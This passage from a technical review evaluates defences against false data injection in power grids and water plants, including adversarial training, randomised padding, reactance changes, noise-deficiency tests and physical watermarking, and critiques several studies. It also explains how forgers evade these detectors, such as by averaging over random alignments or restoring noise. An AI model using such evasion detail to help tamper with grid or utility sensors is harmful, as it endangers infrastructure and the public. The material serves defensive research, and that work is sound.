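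By the study's definitions, an attack is more successful if it needs a smaller change. Adversarial training reduced the average change from 64.5–109 to 44.2–50.6, but the study describes the lower values as a sign of resistance. Its reference list also contains placeholder authors such as "Author, A. and Collaborator, B.", so the paper doesn't seem to have had a careful final check. The detection rates are plausible, since they are close to the better results in the earlier experiment, but they need independent replication.

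Adversarial training has also worked on a much smaller set of inputs. *Towards a more secure reconstruction-based anomaly detection model* (Jahromi, Khalaf and colleagues, 2024) examines the relays that protect power transformers. Such a relay compares the currents on the two sides of a transformer and disconnects it if they don't match, so an intruder who fakes a mismatch can cut off supply. To detect these attacks, the researchers trained four detectors, three of them autoencoders, on simulations of genuine faults. When the relay trips, the detector tries to rebuild the last few milliseconds of nine measurements, and a large error means the fault is probably fake.

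The training data for these detectors contains no attacks, so the researchers needed another source of adversarial examples. They generated random sequences, altered each one until the detector rebuilt it accurately, and then trained the detector to produce a very different output for it. The four detectors caught none of the adversarial examples before this training, and afterwards caught all the held-out examples made by the same method.

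Training on examples from one attack method did not always protect a detector against another. Two of the four detectors, a linear autoencoder and an LSTM, caught none of the second method's examples. Training on the method the attacker used fixed this, but a defender can't count on knowing that method in advance. In one case, the linear autoencoder's precision on the original test data also fell from 88.7% to 76.8%, while a convolutional network's stayed at 100%.

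The random starting sequences didn't have to obey any physical law, and the program didn't check that the finished ones would trip the relay. The researchers also seem to have created the test examples before retraining, so they didn't attack the improved detectors, as an intruder who knew about the retraining would. Li and colleagues did attack their retrained network again, which is probably one reason their results are much less impressive.

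In *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, Madabhushi and Dewri used adversarial training to address a different weakness. Their detector predicts a household's power use from the previous 60 minutes and looks for large errors. If hackers switch on many appliances, a simple network soon starts predicting the higher consumption, and the error disappears. Madabhushi and Dewri added 5% altered examples to the training data. They changed only the latest reading in each example, by 4 to 13 kilowatts, and kept the original value as the correct prediction. This trained the network not to follow sudden surges.

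The effect depended heavily on the type of network:

| Network | Detection rate before | After the simplest method | After a multi-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | 55% | 99% | 99% |
| LSTM | 51% | 95% | 45% |
| Convolutional LSTM | 96% | 96% | 96% |

For the simple network, random changes of the same size worked nearly as well as changes calculated from the gradient, so most of the benefit probably came simply from showing the network some surges. The simulated hackers didn't adapt to the detector, so the test measures how well it handles surges, not how hard it is to evade.

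The false-alarm rate for the simple network fell from 48% to 5%, but the 5% may be too optimistic. The researchers set the threshold so that a fifth of the normal validation scores exceeded it. Each score is the current error divided by the average error so far, and frequent attacks in the test data raise that average, which lowers the scores. In a month without attacks, the false-alarm rate could be closer to 20%.

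An older study shows how easily such a test can overstate how well a defence works. *Adversarial attacks on machine learning cybersecurity defences in Industrial Control Systems* (Anthi, Williams and colleagues, 2021) used data from a small power testbed with four relays. Adversarial examples lowered a random forest's F1 score from 0.61 to as little as 0.55, and retraining on such examples raised it to as much as 0.76. However, the retraining examples were altered copies of readings from the test set. Other altered copies of the same readings remained in the test, and some copies differed from each other by less than 0.1%, so the classifier could have scored well by memorising them.

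Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) designed a newer grid study, *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, to avoid this kind of leak. When they kept the data in time order instead of shuffling it, the macro F1 of a random forest fell from 0.96 to 0.88. Their two strongest attacks reduced it to 0.67 and 0.34, and adversarial training recovered only part of the loss. They describe these attacks as worst cases that no one could carry out on a real grid, so the size of the recovery is weak evidence of how much adversarial training would help against realistic forgeries.

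### When adversarial training is worth using

On this evidence, adversarial training is a useful addition when the designer can generate most of the forgeries an intruder could realistically send. This is easiest in a small installation. If three field controllers collect all of a plant's readings, for example, an intruder can compromise them in only seven combinations, and the designer can generate forgeries for each.

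Thinking in terms of controllers also makes a large grid more manageable. If the 118-bus grid has one remote terminal unit at each bus and an intruder can break into at most three, there are about 274,000 combinations instead of 10^54. A program could sample many of them during training, although each combination still allows a range of false values.

The designer also needs a simulator with realistic states and noise, so that the network doesn't learn to recognise by-products of the simulation. For an attack that manipulates a pump and hides the result, the simulator has to calculate how the plant would respond.

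Forgeries used for training should meet the same constraints as those in a fair test, including the minimum level of harm. Training the network to flag tiny changes would make it flag genuine noise too.

After training, the designer has to choose a new threshold from normal data and attack the new network from scratch. For this test, the designer should keep some combinations of controllers and at least one attack method out of training. Another copy of the network, trained on ordinary random forgeries, is a useful comparison. If that copy does just as well, as the simple network did in the household study, the more complicated method is unnecessary.

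### Screening for adversarial examples

A screen is a second classifier that decides whether an input is adversarial. Only inputs it classifies as ordinary go on to the detector. In computer vision, the designer trains the screen on ordinary pictures and adversarial versions of them, assuming that the alterations leave a recognisable pattern. That assumption is reasonable for photographs, because a camera doesn't produce carefully calculated changes to thousands of pixels.

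Li and colleagues trained their screen on ordinary forgeries and adversarial versions of the same forgeries. They tried several network designs, but the training never converged. Their explanation is that an adversarial forgery is just another forgery, so a screen has nothing distinctive to learn. In the three-bus loop, for example, an intruder might start with the false change (0.3, 0, −0.3) and add (−0.1, 0, 0.1) to evade the detector. The total, (0.2, 0, −0.2), is a consistent forgery that the intruder could have chosen in the first place.

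The algebra is correct but doesn't explain the failure, because two groups of readings can obey the same physical rules and still differ statistically. Genuine readings also obey these rules, apart from noise, yet the original network could distinguish them from forgeries with 98.9% accuracy.

The original network could already separate ordinary forgeries from adversarial ones, which was the screen's job. It labelled 98.6% of the ordinary forgeries as attacks and 81–99% of the adversarial ones as normal, so reversing its two labels would give a screen with an accuracy of about 90–99% on these groups. The groups were clearly distinguishable, so the problem probably lay in the training. One possible reason is that the attack stops as soon as the network labels a forgery "normal". Many adversarial forgeries may therefore lie only just across the network's dividing line, which a second network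 would have to locate very precisely.

The researchers also plotted the readings in two dimensions and found that the ordinary and adversarial forgeries overlapped. But reducing 186 readings to two coordinates can easily hide a difference that a network could use to tell them apart.

A screen that only reversed the detector's labels would be useless, because it would also reject every genuine reading that the detector accepts. In a control room, the screen has to separate adversarial forgeries from genuine readings, but Li and colleagues never trained theirs on genuine readings. If they had, it would have been doing the same job as an adversarially trained detector, with the same difficulty in covering all possible attacks. An intruder who knew about the screen could also include its error in the gradient and evade both networks at once.

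A screen can still help against forgeries with a known flaw, until an intruder corrects that flaw. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* describes a test for one such flaw, missing noise.

### Guarantees instead of tests

An attack test can show that a detector is weak, but it can't prove that the detector is safe, because a better attack may exist. Certified robustness tries to supply that proof. The most common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier gives the winning answer with probability p, no change shorter than

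R = σ · q(p)

can alter the result. Here q(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. For p = 0.99, q is about 2.33.

In vision, a certificate is valuable if R is larger than any change that a person would overlook. Changes to a grid's measurements have no such limit. Suppose the smoothed detector catches a forgery in the three-bus loop with p = 0.99, using noise of 0.05, the same as the meters' own. It will also catch every version of that forgery within a distance of 0.12. But if the intruder moves z12 and z23 by another 0.3 in opposite directions, the distance is 0.42. Covering that distance would require noise of 0.18, more than three times the meters' own and nearly as large as the flow on one of the lines. That much noise would make forgeries much harder to detect.

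Hoque and colleagues also tried randomised smoothing on their grid detector, and it too recovered only part of the lost performance. Most work on certificates in neighbouring fields concerns other kinds of data. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), for example, certifies a classifier of network traffic. In its tests, the detector withstood more attacks than the certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points, as one would expect from a cautious guarantee. But traffic features don't have to satisfy power-flow equations, so the result doesn't carry over directly to sensor readings.

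A certificate for a grid would be more useful if the program added noise to the state instead of directly to the readings. It would draw small random changes c to the voltage angles and add the resulting changes Hc to the readings, so that every noisy copy obeyed the DC model. The same formula would give a radius in degrees of false angle, which an engineer could convert into megawatts on a particular line. This would avoid protecting against changes that bad data detection already catches. The guarantee would not cover forgeries beyond the radius, and it would hold only approximately under the AC model.

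## Defences that add randomness or use the physics

An intruder who tunes forged readings against a copy of the detector relies on the real detector giving the same answer. A defender can make that less likely by changing the detector, or the grid itself, in ways the intruder can't predict. Other defences use the physics of the system, such as checking that readings contain the noise real meters produce, protecting some of the meters, or adding a secret signal to the plant's commands.

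### Random input padding

Li and colleagues proposed a defence that uses randomness in the 2021 study that found distillation and adversarial training inadequate on a simulated 118-bus grid. They gave the neural network more inputs than the grid has readings and filled the spare inputs with zeros. For each new set of readings, a program chooses at random how many zeros go before the readings and how many go after them. With two zeros, the readings from the three-bus loop could reach the network as (0, 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2), (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0) or (0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0).

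Not even the operator knows in advance which input will receive which reading. The designer has to pad the training data in the same way, because a network trained on fixed positions would treat one meter's reading as another's. State estimation still uses the original readings.

If the grid has m readings and the network has P inputs, there are P − m zeros and P − m + 1 possible alignments. Suppose a forgery fools the network in exactly one alignment and the network catches it in all the others. The detection rate is then

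1 − 1/(P − m + 1)

This grid has 186 readings, so a network with 200 inputs allows 15 alignments. The ideal rate is therefore 14/15, or 93%. If the same forgery works in five alignments, the rate falls to 67%. Li and colleagues expected most forgeries to work in very few alignments, because attacks that take many small steps tend to fit one version of a network closely and fail on others.

Their simulations partly confirmed this. Adding one or two zeros raised the detection rate sharply, and further zeros raised it more slowly until it levelled off. The rates didn't follow the formula exactly, because some forgeries worked in several alignments. Padding lowered accuracy on ordinary data from 98.9% to about 96%, about as much as adversarial training does.

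The formula also suggests that the randomness may be unnecessary. A program could test each set of readings in all 15 alignments and take a majority vote, which would always detect a forgery that the network misses in only one alignment.

### Attackers who know about the randomness

The idea came from computer vision. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) describes a defence that resizes each picture at random and then pads it with zeros. Padding by a single pixel allows only four positions, but it still helped, much as one or two zeros did on the grid. Against the strongest attack the designers tried, the defended model still classified 32.8% of pictures correctly. They considered a broader attack on all the random choices computationally impossible.

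*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) carried out that attack and reduced the 32.8% to zero. Instead of fooling the network for one random choice, the attacker looks for a change that works on average over all of them. For padded grid readings, this would mean

maximise over δ: average over k of L(f(pad_k(z + δ)), y)

where pad_k places the readings in alignment k and the other symbols are as before. The test on pictures was strict, since it counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. The same approach defeated a defence that randomly switches off parts of a network. Its designers had tested it with a single-step attack, which sees only one random draw.

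Averaging would be easier on the grid in that the attacker can include all 15 alignments at every step, but harder because the forgery must also obey the balance rules and use only compromised meters. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could do this, and expect it to take more work and to limit the false data the attacker can inject. They didn't test it, but their earlier attack with unseen readings used a similar method and usually succeeded.

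*Obfuscated Gradients* argues that limiting an attacker's computing time is not a meaningful defence, because an attack that takes ten seconds instead of one still works. The argument is weaker for a plant, where a forgery that arrives after the next poll is useless. But an intruder can often do much of the calculation in advance, so the 93% is not a safe estimate against an intruder who knows about the padding.

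### Pseudo-features instead of zeros

Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid*, extended zero padding to grids of 14 to 300 buses. They trained on several padded copies of each sample. This matters most for the smallest grid, where the added zeros can easily outnumber the 20 readings. In June 2026 Riya and colleagues replaced the zeros with invented readings they call pseudo-features. For each set of readings, a tree-based model identifies the meters that matter least to the classification. The defence then draws random values from those meters' usual distributions and appends them to the set.

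The table shows the share of adapted forgeries that each version caught.

| Grid | Zero padding | Pseudo-features |
|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| 30-bus | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| 118-bus | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| 300-bus | 95.0% | 96.1% |

The averages are 93.8% and 93.9%. With 1,000 forgeries in a test, chance would often produce a difference of a percentage point, so there is no good evidence that pseudo-features work better than zeros. Pseudo-features make the network about three times as large as an undefended one and raise the training time from 10 to 35 seconds, but they barely change the time needed to check a reading.

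Riya and colleagues offer a proof that pseudo-features break the condition a = Hc, under which a forgery passes bad data detection. They treat the invented values as extra columns R of the measurement matrix, giving H′ = [H | R], and show that this changes the set of readings consistent with the model. But the extra columns only make that set larger. Any forgery Hc still fits perfectly, because it equals H′ multiplied by c with zeros added at the end.

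In the three-bus loop, for example, H has three rows and two columns. Adding a third column of (1, 1, 1) leaves the forgery (0.3, 0, −0.3) consistent and also makes the uniform change (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) consistent, which the residual test used to catch. Three independent columns can fit any three readings, so the test would never raise an alarm. This doesn't happen in practice because the padding goes only to the neural network.

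The high detection rates therefore need another explanation, which may be the threat model. The attacker knew the network and its training data but not the padding, and so tuned each forgery against a different detector from the one in use. Riya and colleagues mention an attack aimed at randomised models but give no separate results for it, and they leave adaptive attacks to later work. Until someone runs the averaging attack on a padded grid detector, padding is best regarded as an easily added obstacle to intruders who don't expect it.

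### A pool of changing models

Chen and colleagues change the network instead of its input. Their moving target defence starts from an ordinary detector and builds a pool of ten related ones:

1. Copy the original network ten times and change each copy's parameters at random by up to 10%.
2. Retrain each copy on forgeries of a different typical size, so that the copies separate normal readings from attacks in different ways.
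3. Retrain some of the copies on adversarial examples as well.
4. Let the ten copies vote on each set of readings.
5. Replace the whole pool from time to time.

On a simulated 14-bus grid, a pool with six adversarially trained copies caught 94.2% of forgeries that the attacker had tuned against the original network. Building the pool took just over an hour (3,832 seconds), and the same method would take about two hours for the 118-bus grid. Ten networks can check a set of readings in about a ten-thousandth of a second, so almost all the time goes into training.

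The attacker in this test knew the original network but none of the ten copies. An attacker who stole the whole pool could tune a forgery against every copy at once. Replacing the pool regularly limits how long stolen copies are useful, which is the main argument for a moving target over a fixed group of models.

### Changing the grid as well

The operator can also change H with distributed flexible AC transmission system (D-FACTS) devices, which raise or lower the reactance of a power line. A forger who uses the old H then produces readings that no longer balance.

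Suppose the operator halves the reactance of the line between buses 1 and 2 in the loop. The same customers draw the same power, but the flows move from 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.36, 0.44 and 0.26, and the loop rule becomes

0.5 · z12 + z23 = z13

A forger who still adds (0.3, 0, −0.3) now causes a mismatch of 0.15. With the meter noise of 0.05 used earlier, the residual test would detect this a little over a quarter of the time at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the operator had changed the reactance by only 10%, the mismatch would be 0.03 and the test would almost never detect it. A residual test alone therefore needs large reactance changes, which are expensive because they move the grid away from the cheapest arrangement of flows and generators.

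Chen and colleagues combined smaller changes with learned detectors. In the table, the "angle" is how far the operator has turned the set of consistent readings away from the old one, and the last column is the increase in generating cost.

| Defence on the 14-bus grid | Angle | Detection rate | Training time | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of ten, six adversarially trained | none | 94.2% | 3,832 s | none |
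| Reactance changes and residual test | 0.4 | above 99% | none | 1.6% |
| Reactance changes and one retrained network | 0.4 | above 99% | 19 s | 1.6% |
| Reactance changes and pool of ten, none adversarially trained | 0.35 | above 99% | 1,092 s | 0.96% |
| Reactance changes and pool of ten, one adversarially trained | 0.15 | above 99% | 1,551 s | 0.1% |

For a grid that spends $1 billion a year on generation, the difference between 1.6% and 0.1% is $15 million a year. The learned detectors account for most of the detections in the last row. With the same angle of 0.15, the residual test alone caught only 9% of the forgeries.

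Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the operator needs to change the reactances only every few hours, before an intruder can learn the new values. The operator can plan the next setting and train its pool while the current one is in use. For the 118-bus grid, training a pool like the one in the last row would take about an hour, which fits within the interval between changes.

The cost estimate excludes the devices on the grounds that the grid already has them. An operator without them would have to buy and install them. Every program that uses H also needs the new values as soon as they change, or genuine readings will fail the residual test.

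Reactance changes can't expose every forgery. In the loop, a forger who adds the same amount to z13 and z23 satisfies both the old rule and the new one, because the flow on the altered line stays the same. The 14-bus study changed the reactance of seven lines in a grid with 13 unknown angles, so at least 13 − 7 = 6 independent forgeries leave all seven flows unchanged and remain consistent. The random forgeries in the simulation would rarely be of this kind, but an intruder who knew which lines had the devices could choose one that was, and the learned detectors would then have to catch it.

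Chen and colleagues call the angle the smallest principal angle. By the standard definition, that angle is zero whenever the old and new sets of consistent readings overlap, as they do when forgeries survive. Anyone reproducing the study should check which angle the code calculates.

The comparison with other defences is also uneven. Chen and colleagues report that adversarial training and distillation caught none of the forgeries from an attacker who follows every update. They tested their own defence against an attacker whose knowledge of both the network and the grid was outdated. The results show that keeping an attacker's knowledge out of date is valuable, but not how the pool would perform against an attacker who follows every update.

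### Forgeries with too little noise

Some forgers don't know H and instead train a neural network to produce convincing readings from recorded ones. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, from October 2026, explains why these forgeries tend to be too clean. Training usually minimises the squared error between the network's output and the recorded readings. The best possible output for an input u is then the average of all the readings that could go with it:

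G(u) = E[z | u]

If a meter reads 100 on average under certain conditions, with random errors of about 1, the best prediction is 100 every time. A forgery made from such predictions reproduces the pattern without the noise, so its residual is much smaller than that of a genuine reading. The ordinary test does not detect this because it raises an alarm only when the residual is large.

The two-sided test uses the same weighted sum of squared residuals, J, but has a lower limit as well as an upper one. The engineer sets both limits from normal readings, so that 2.5% of them fall outside each limit. The table gives results for three kinds of generated forgery under the full AC model.

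| Grid | Typical J, normal readings | Typical J, forgeries | Caught by ordinary test | Caught by two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 40.2 | 1.9 to 10.0 | 1–5% | 89–93% |
| 118-bus | 354.7 | 8.0 to 16.0 | 2–5% | 99% |

The test does better on the larger grid because J combines more independent checks, 356 instead of 41. Random variation in J is about 22% of its average with 41 checks and 7% with 356, so an unusually low value is easier to detect.

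The extra calculation takes less than a millionth of a second, compared with 45 milliseconds for the state estimation that the operator already runs. False alarms are a bigger problem. Both tests flagged about 4% of normal readings, or about 864 a day with a poll every four seconds. The engineer could reduce false alarms by setting the lower limit much lower. With Gaussian noise, a limit of about 18 on the 14-bus grid would flag only one normal set of readings in 1,000 and still catch more than half of each kind of forgery, since their typical values are all 10 or less.

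An intruder might stop training the network early, before it has removed all the noise. The study tested this on the 14-bus grid. The two-sided test's detection rate fell as low as 61% partway through training, but at that stage the ordinary test was still catching some of the forgeries. Whenever the ordinary test caught 6% or fewer, the two-sided test caught at least 73%.

### What the two-sided test misses

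The classical forgery, which adds Hc to genuine readings, leaves J unchanged, so the two-sided test can't detect it either.

An intruder can also put the noise back by adding random errors to the generated readings. The study left this attack for future work. The intruder would need to match the real noise level fairly closely, because J grows with the square of the noise level. On the 14-bus grid, most normal values of J lie between 25 and 60, so the added noise would have to be within roughly 20% of the real level. On the 118-bus grid, the margin would be about 7%. An intruder with a long record of past readings could probably estimate the noise that well.

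The test also depends on how the real meters behave. Detection on the 14-bus grid fell to 70–88% when the noise was correlated between meters or didn't follow a Gaussian distribution. The simulated intruder also replaced every reading. An intruder who replaced only some would leave genuine noise in the rest, which would probably make J look more normal.

Switching lines causes much less trouble. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (Liu, Wu and Liu, November 2026) followed up the finding. With Gaussian noise, the distribution of J under normal conditions depends on the number of independent checks, not on how the lines connect. An engineer can therefore set the limits once and keep them when a line opens or closes, as long as state estimation uses the current wiring. If the number of checks changes slightly, dividing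 J by that number largely corrects for it.

They trained a small network on J for one arrangement of lines and tested it on others. Its average F1 stayed above 0.98 on four simulated grids. On the 14-bus grid, the F1 of a detector trained on the raw readings fell from 0.75 to zero. Simple limits on J, set without examples of attacks, scored 0.97.

Correlated noise again hurt performance, reducing F1 to about 0.64. A test with that score is useless in practice, because an alarm that is always on scores 0.67 when half the readings are forged. Engineers should therefore measure how the errors of real meters are correlated before relying on this test. The forgeries it targets are serious enough to justify the effort. On the worst-affected line of the 14-bus grid, they raised the typical error in the estimated flow from 0.3 MW to 4.9 MW, about 16% of the flow.

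### Learning the balance rules from recent readings

Residual tests need an accurate H, which an operator may not have if line data are old or devices keep changing the grid. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* describes a detector that learns the balance rules from a window of recent readings. It divides each set of readings by its overall size and subtracts the average set. Singular value decomposition then ranks directions by how strongly the readings vary along them. The detector keeps the strongest directions, one for each unknown angle. The remaining directions should contain little except noise, so the detector raises an alarm if a set of readings extends too far along them.

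In the three-bus loop, the calculation would find two strong directions and a weak one proportional to (1, −1, 1), which is the loop rule. The paper warns against dividing each sensor's readings by their own spread, the usual preparation for machine learning, because this changes the balance rules. It does change them, but the new rules are still linear, so the same calculation could find them. The scaling probably does more practical harm by magnifying the noise of meters whose readings barely vary.

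On simulated grids of 14 to 118 buses, the method's score rose clearly during small forgeries that several learned detectors missed or flagged at the wrong time. It worked with meter noise up to about 0.01 per unit (measured as a fraction of the grid's reference power), twice the level the researchers normally used. On the 118-bus grid, its F1 fell by less than 0.2 when up to about 135 meters were missing.

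A forgery that equals Hc exactly has no component in the weak directions, so the method's theoretical advantage depends on the forger having an imperfect estimate of H. Errors in that estimate make part of the forgery inconsistent, but this part shrinks with the square root of the number of readings the forger has recorded, so four times as many readings halve it. An intruder with exact data for a small area can make a forgery with no inconsistent part. The method might still flag that forgery if the grid rarely moves in the forgery's direction, but it would then flag an unusual genuine state for the same reason.

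Checking one set of 186 readings from a 118-bus grid takes only about 13,000 multiplications. The researchers recommend a window of at least 240 samples, which is 16 minutes of SCADA data polled every four seconds but only 8 seconds of PMU data. Eight seconds of steady operation would show little about how 117 angles vary, so a PMU user needs far more than 240 samples.

A longer window also helps detect sustained attacks. The method subtracts the window's average, so a constant forgery that fills a fraction q of the window keeps only 1 − q of its original signal. With a rolling 16-minute window, half the signal is gone after eight minutes and all of it after sixteen.

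The method must learn new rules after a line switches or its reactance changes. The researchers propose updating the calculation step by step for small changes and repeating it in full after large ones. Under the AC model, the score became noisier because no sharp boundary separates strong directions from weak ones.

### Protected and independent meters

All these methods are meant to detect a forgery after it arrives. An operator can instead prevent a consistent forgery by securing enough meters. If H_p contains the rows of H for the secured meters, the forger must choose a false state change c that satisfies H_p c = 0. When the secured readings determine the whole state, the only solution is c = 0.

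In the loop, protecting z13 and z23 is enough, because the forger can then alter only z12, and changing z12 alone breaks the loop rule. A change small enough to pass as noise could still get through, but it would move the estimated flows only slightly.

Complete protection needs at least one secure meter for each unknown, which means 117 of the 186 meters in the 118-bus example, or 299 of the 1,122 in the 300-bus grid that Liu, Ning and Reiter studied. Partial protection also helps, since securing each additional independent meter removes one independent way to forge the state. An operator with a limited budget might start with meters on the lines that run closest to their limits, where a false reading could do the most damage.

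PMUs offer an independent check because they measure angles directly. If the loop had one at bus 2, a forger who shifted the angle there by 0.3 would also have to falsify the PMU's reading. But Li and colleagues point out that IEEE C37.118, a protocol used to transmit PMU data, lacks the necessary security mechanisms. An intruder on that network could forge the PMU reading along with the others.

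The main drawback is cost. Chen and colleagues mention tamper-proof field controllers with encryption as one option but note their high capital cost. Someone also has to visit remote sites to install them. Encryption protects a reading in transit, but not if an intruder alters it inside the meter or controller before it is encrypted. The set of protected meters may also stop being sufficient after a line opens, so the operator should check it for every common grid arrangement.

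Even so, protecting readings offers a guarantee that no learned detector does. It holds however skilled the intruder is, as long as those readings are secure and the grid model is right.

### A secret signal in the commands

Replays are particularly hard to detect, and none of the methods in Blakely's tests caught one. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) notes that an intruder also needs very little knowledge to attempt one.

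Physical watermarking detects replayed sensor recordings by adding a small random signal to the commands for a valve, pump or generator. The control centre checks that the sensor readings show the expected response to that signal. A recording contains the response to an earlier signal, so it doesn't match.

For example, the tank has an area of 2 square metres and an inflow of 3 cubic metres an hour. Each minute, the controller randomly raises or lowers the inflow by 10%, which moves the level an extra 2.5 millimetres up or down. If the level sensor has random errors of 5 millimetres, one minute of readings is almost no help in telling live readings from a replay. The detector therefore multiplies each change in level by +1 if the controller raised the inflow and by −1 if it lowered it, then averages the results over many minutes. The average should be about 2.5 millimetres for live readings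 and about zero for a replay.

The detector needs about 290 minutes to separate these reliably, with a threshold halfway between them and a margin of three standard deviations. Doubling the signal cuts the time to a quarter, about 72 minutes, but it also disturbs the tank twice as much and wears the valve more.

*An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) optimises the watermark signal to best balance detection and control performance. The best signal depends on how the plant responds to commands, which the engineer may not know precisely. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) proves that a program can learn this response while the plant runs and still converge on the best signal.

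Other designs try to reduce the disturbance. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* describes earlier work that switches the signal on only periodically. This disturbs the plant less but leaves gaps in which a replay can go unnoticed. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) designs the controller and the signal together, instead of adding a signal to an already tuned controller. It also chooses which commands carry the signal. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) builds the signal from randomly delayed estimates of the plant's own state. Its designers hope this will detect attacks better and disturb the plant less, but they concede that the analysis is very complicated.

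Watermarking does little against an intruder who adds a constant error to live readings, because those readings still contain the response to the secret signal. An intruder who can read the commands and has a good model of the plant can calculate the expected response and add it to forged readings. The signal must therefore be hidden from whoever controls the sensors, which is difficult if the same field controller handles both commands and readings. Many pumps can only be on or off, so an engineer would have to vary the timing of their commands instead of their size.

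## Choosing a defence for a particular installation and keeping it working

Few installations can use every defence described so far. A secret signal needs a valve or pump that the controller can adjust finely, reactance changes need special devices on the lines, and adversarial training needs a simulator. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to ask first whether an established technology already meets the need, and whether they have the capacity to maintain an AI system. Physical checks and well-protected meters are the established technologies against forged readings, so they come first.

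### Six questions, in order

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do the readings determine the state, with some to spare? | Use the residual test, with a lower limit as well as an upper one | Use balances around single tanks or junctions; grid-wide residual tests and reactance changes won't work |
| 2. Can the operator authenticate or duplicate key meters? | Do this before buying a learned detector | Assume an intruder can forge them, and test the detector accordingly |
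| 3. Is there a trustworthy simulator? | Consider adversarial training and attack classifiers | Use models or equations learned from normal operation |
| 4. Can the operator vary the plant safely? | Consider reactance changes on a grid, or a secret signal in a plant | Vary only the detector or the communications network |
| 5. Do staff have time to examine alarms? | Set the learned detector's threshold to fit that time | Use only checks that rarely go off |
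| 6. Does the configuration stay the same for months? | Any suitable model, retrained occasionally | Use formulas that take the current wiring, or one model per common arrangement |

The answer to the first question can differ from one part of a grid to another. If no other reading can check a meter, its residual is always zero, whatever it reads. An engineer can find such meters by deleting each row of H in turn and seeing when the remaining rows no longer determine the state. The engineer can usefully repeat this with all the readings from one field controller deleted together. If the rest still determine the state, an intruder who has taken over only that controller can't make a large forgery that passes the residual test.

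Duplicate sensors need separate connections. A second level sensor on the same controller helps when the first one breaks, but an intruder who has taken over the controller can forge both readings.

An engineer can test a simulator by feeding it a week of recorded commands and comparing its output with the recorded readings. The differences should look like sensor noise both in steady operation and during disturbances. If they look like noise only in steady operation, the simulated attacks will be least realistic when a real attack could do the most damage.

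If the physical process has to stay as it is, the operator can still replace the detection models regularly. Zografopoulos and colleagues also describe changing communication paths and network addresses. This makes it harder for an intruder to map the network but offers little protection against a meter the intruder already controls.

The answer to the fifth question should be a number of alarms per day. If the person on shift can spare 30 minutes a day and each check takes 15 minutes, they can handle two alarms a day. The engineer sets the threshold to stay within that limit and then measures how many attacks the detector still catches. If it catches too few to be useful, the plant is better off without it.

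Sites without permanent staff may need earlier alarms, according to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). The detection deadline has to allow for the time a technician needs to reach the site.

Frequent changes in configuration limit how much data a model can learn from. If readings are as strongly correlated as in the earlier one-second example, a line arrangement that lasts a week provides only about 3,000 independent values. That is enough to set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, but not for a 0.01% rate.

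### A transmission control centre

A hypothetical control centre runs a grid that resembles the simulated 118-bus network with 356 independent checks. It polls its meters every four seconds, has engineers on duty day and night, and keeps an accurate model of the grid. Crews open or close lines most days. The grid has no devices for changing line reactance.

The centre already runs the ordinary residual test, so the easiest improvement is to add a lower limit on the score, which catches forgeries with too little noise. Allowing one false alarm a week means flagging about one genuine set of readings in 150,000. If the noise is Gaussian and independent between meters, a lower limit of about 250 achieves this. The generated forgeries in the earlier simulations typically scored far below 250, so the limit should catch nearly all of them. Before setting the limit, the engineers would have to measure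 how the errors of their own meters are correlated.

Next, the centre should secure the meters on the lines that run closest to their limits. An intruder could still forge consistent readings on the unsecured meters. To detect this, the centre can use its simulator to train a detector on past grid states and on forgeries that an intruder could send from a few compromised substations. The inputs should include breaker positions because lines switch so often. The engineers should set the threshold to give perhaps two alarms a day and measure how often the detector catches forgeries of several sizes on important lines.

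Buying reactance devices only for this purpose would be hard to justify before the centre has taken these cheaper steps. The centre could instead replace its learned models every few weeks.

### A small water utility

Suppose a water utility has one treatment site. A single field controller reads an inflow meter, an outflow meter and a level sensor on a tank of 2 square metres. The inlet valve and pumps are either on or off. One operator visits daily and is otherwise on call, and nobody on the staff works in security.

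The three sensors allow one physical check, the tank balance. Normally 3 cubic metres an hour flow in and 1.8 flow out, so the level rises by 10 millimetres a minute. If the check compares the change in level with the metered flows over the past hour and tolerates a difference of 50 millimetres, it will detect a frozen level reading after about five minutes. But a forged reading whose error grows by 30 millimetres an hour can pass, and an intruder who takes over the controller can forge all three readings so that they agree.

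The second question therefore matters most here. A float switch near the top of the tank can be wired to a siren and a telephone dialler instead of the controller, so that they go off when the water is too high, whatever the operator's screen shows. A second switch can warn of a nearly empty tank. Neither switch can detect a chemical overdose, so the operator should also keep testing the water by hand. The controller should not be reachable from the internet.

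Without a simulator, the operator can't use adversarial training, and valves that only open or close can't carry a small watermark signal. The operator can still run a cruder test by closing the inlet by hand for ten minutes. The level should fall by 150 millimetres, whereas a replayed recording of the tank filling would show a rise of 100 millimetres. The operator should vary the time of the test and run it only when the tank holds enough water.

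This utility should not buy a neural network. It has nobody to investigate the alarms or retrain the model, and the float switches, the balance and the manual tests cover its most obvious dangers. If it later shares an engineer with neighbouring utilities, equations fitted to its own data, as in GeCo, would be a reasonable next step.

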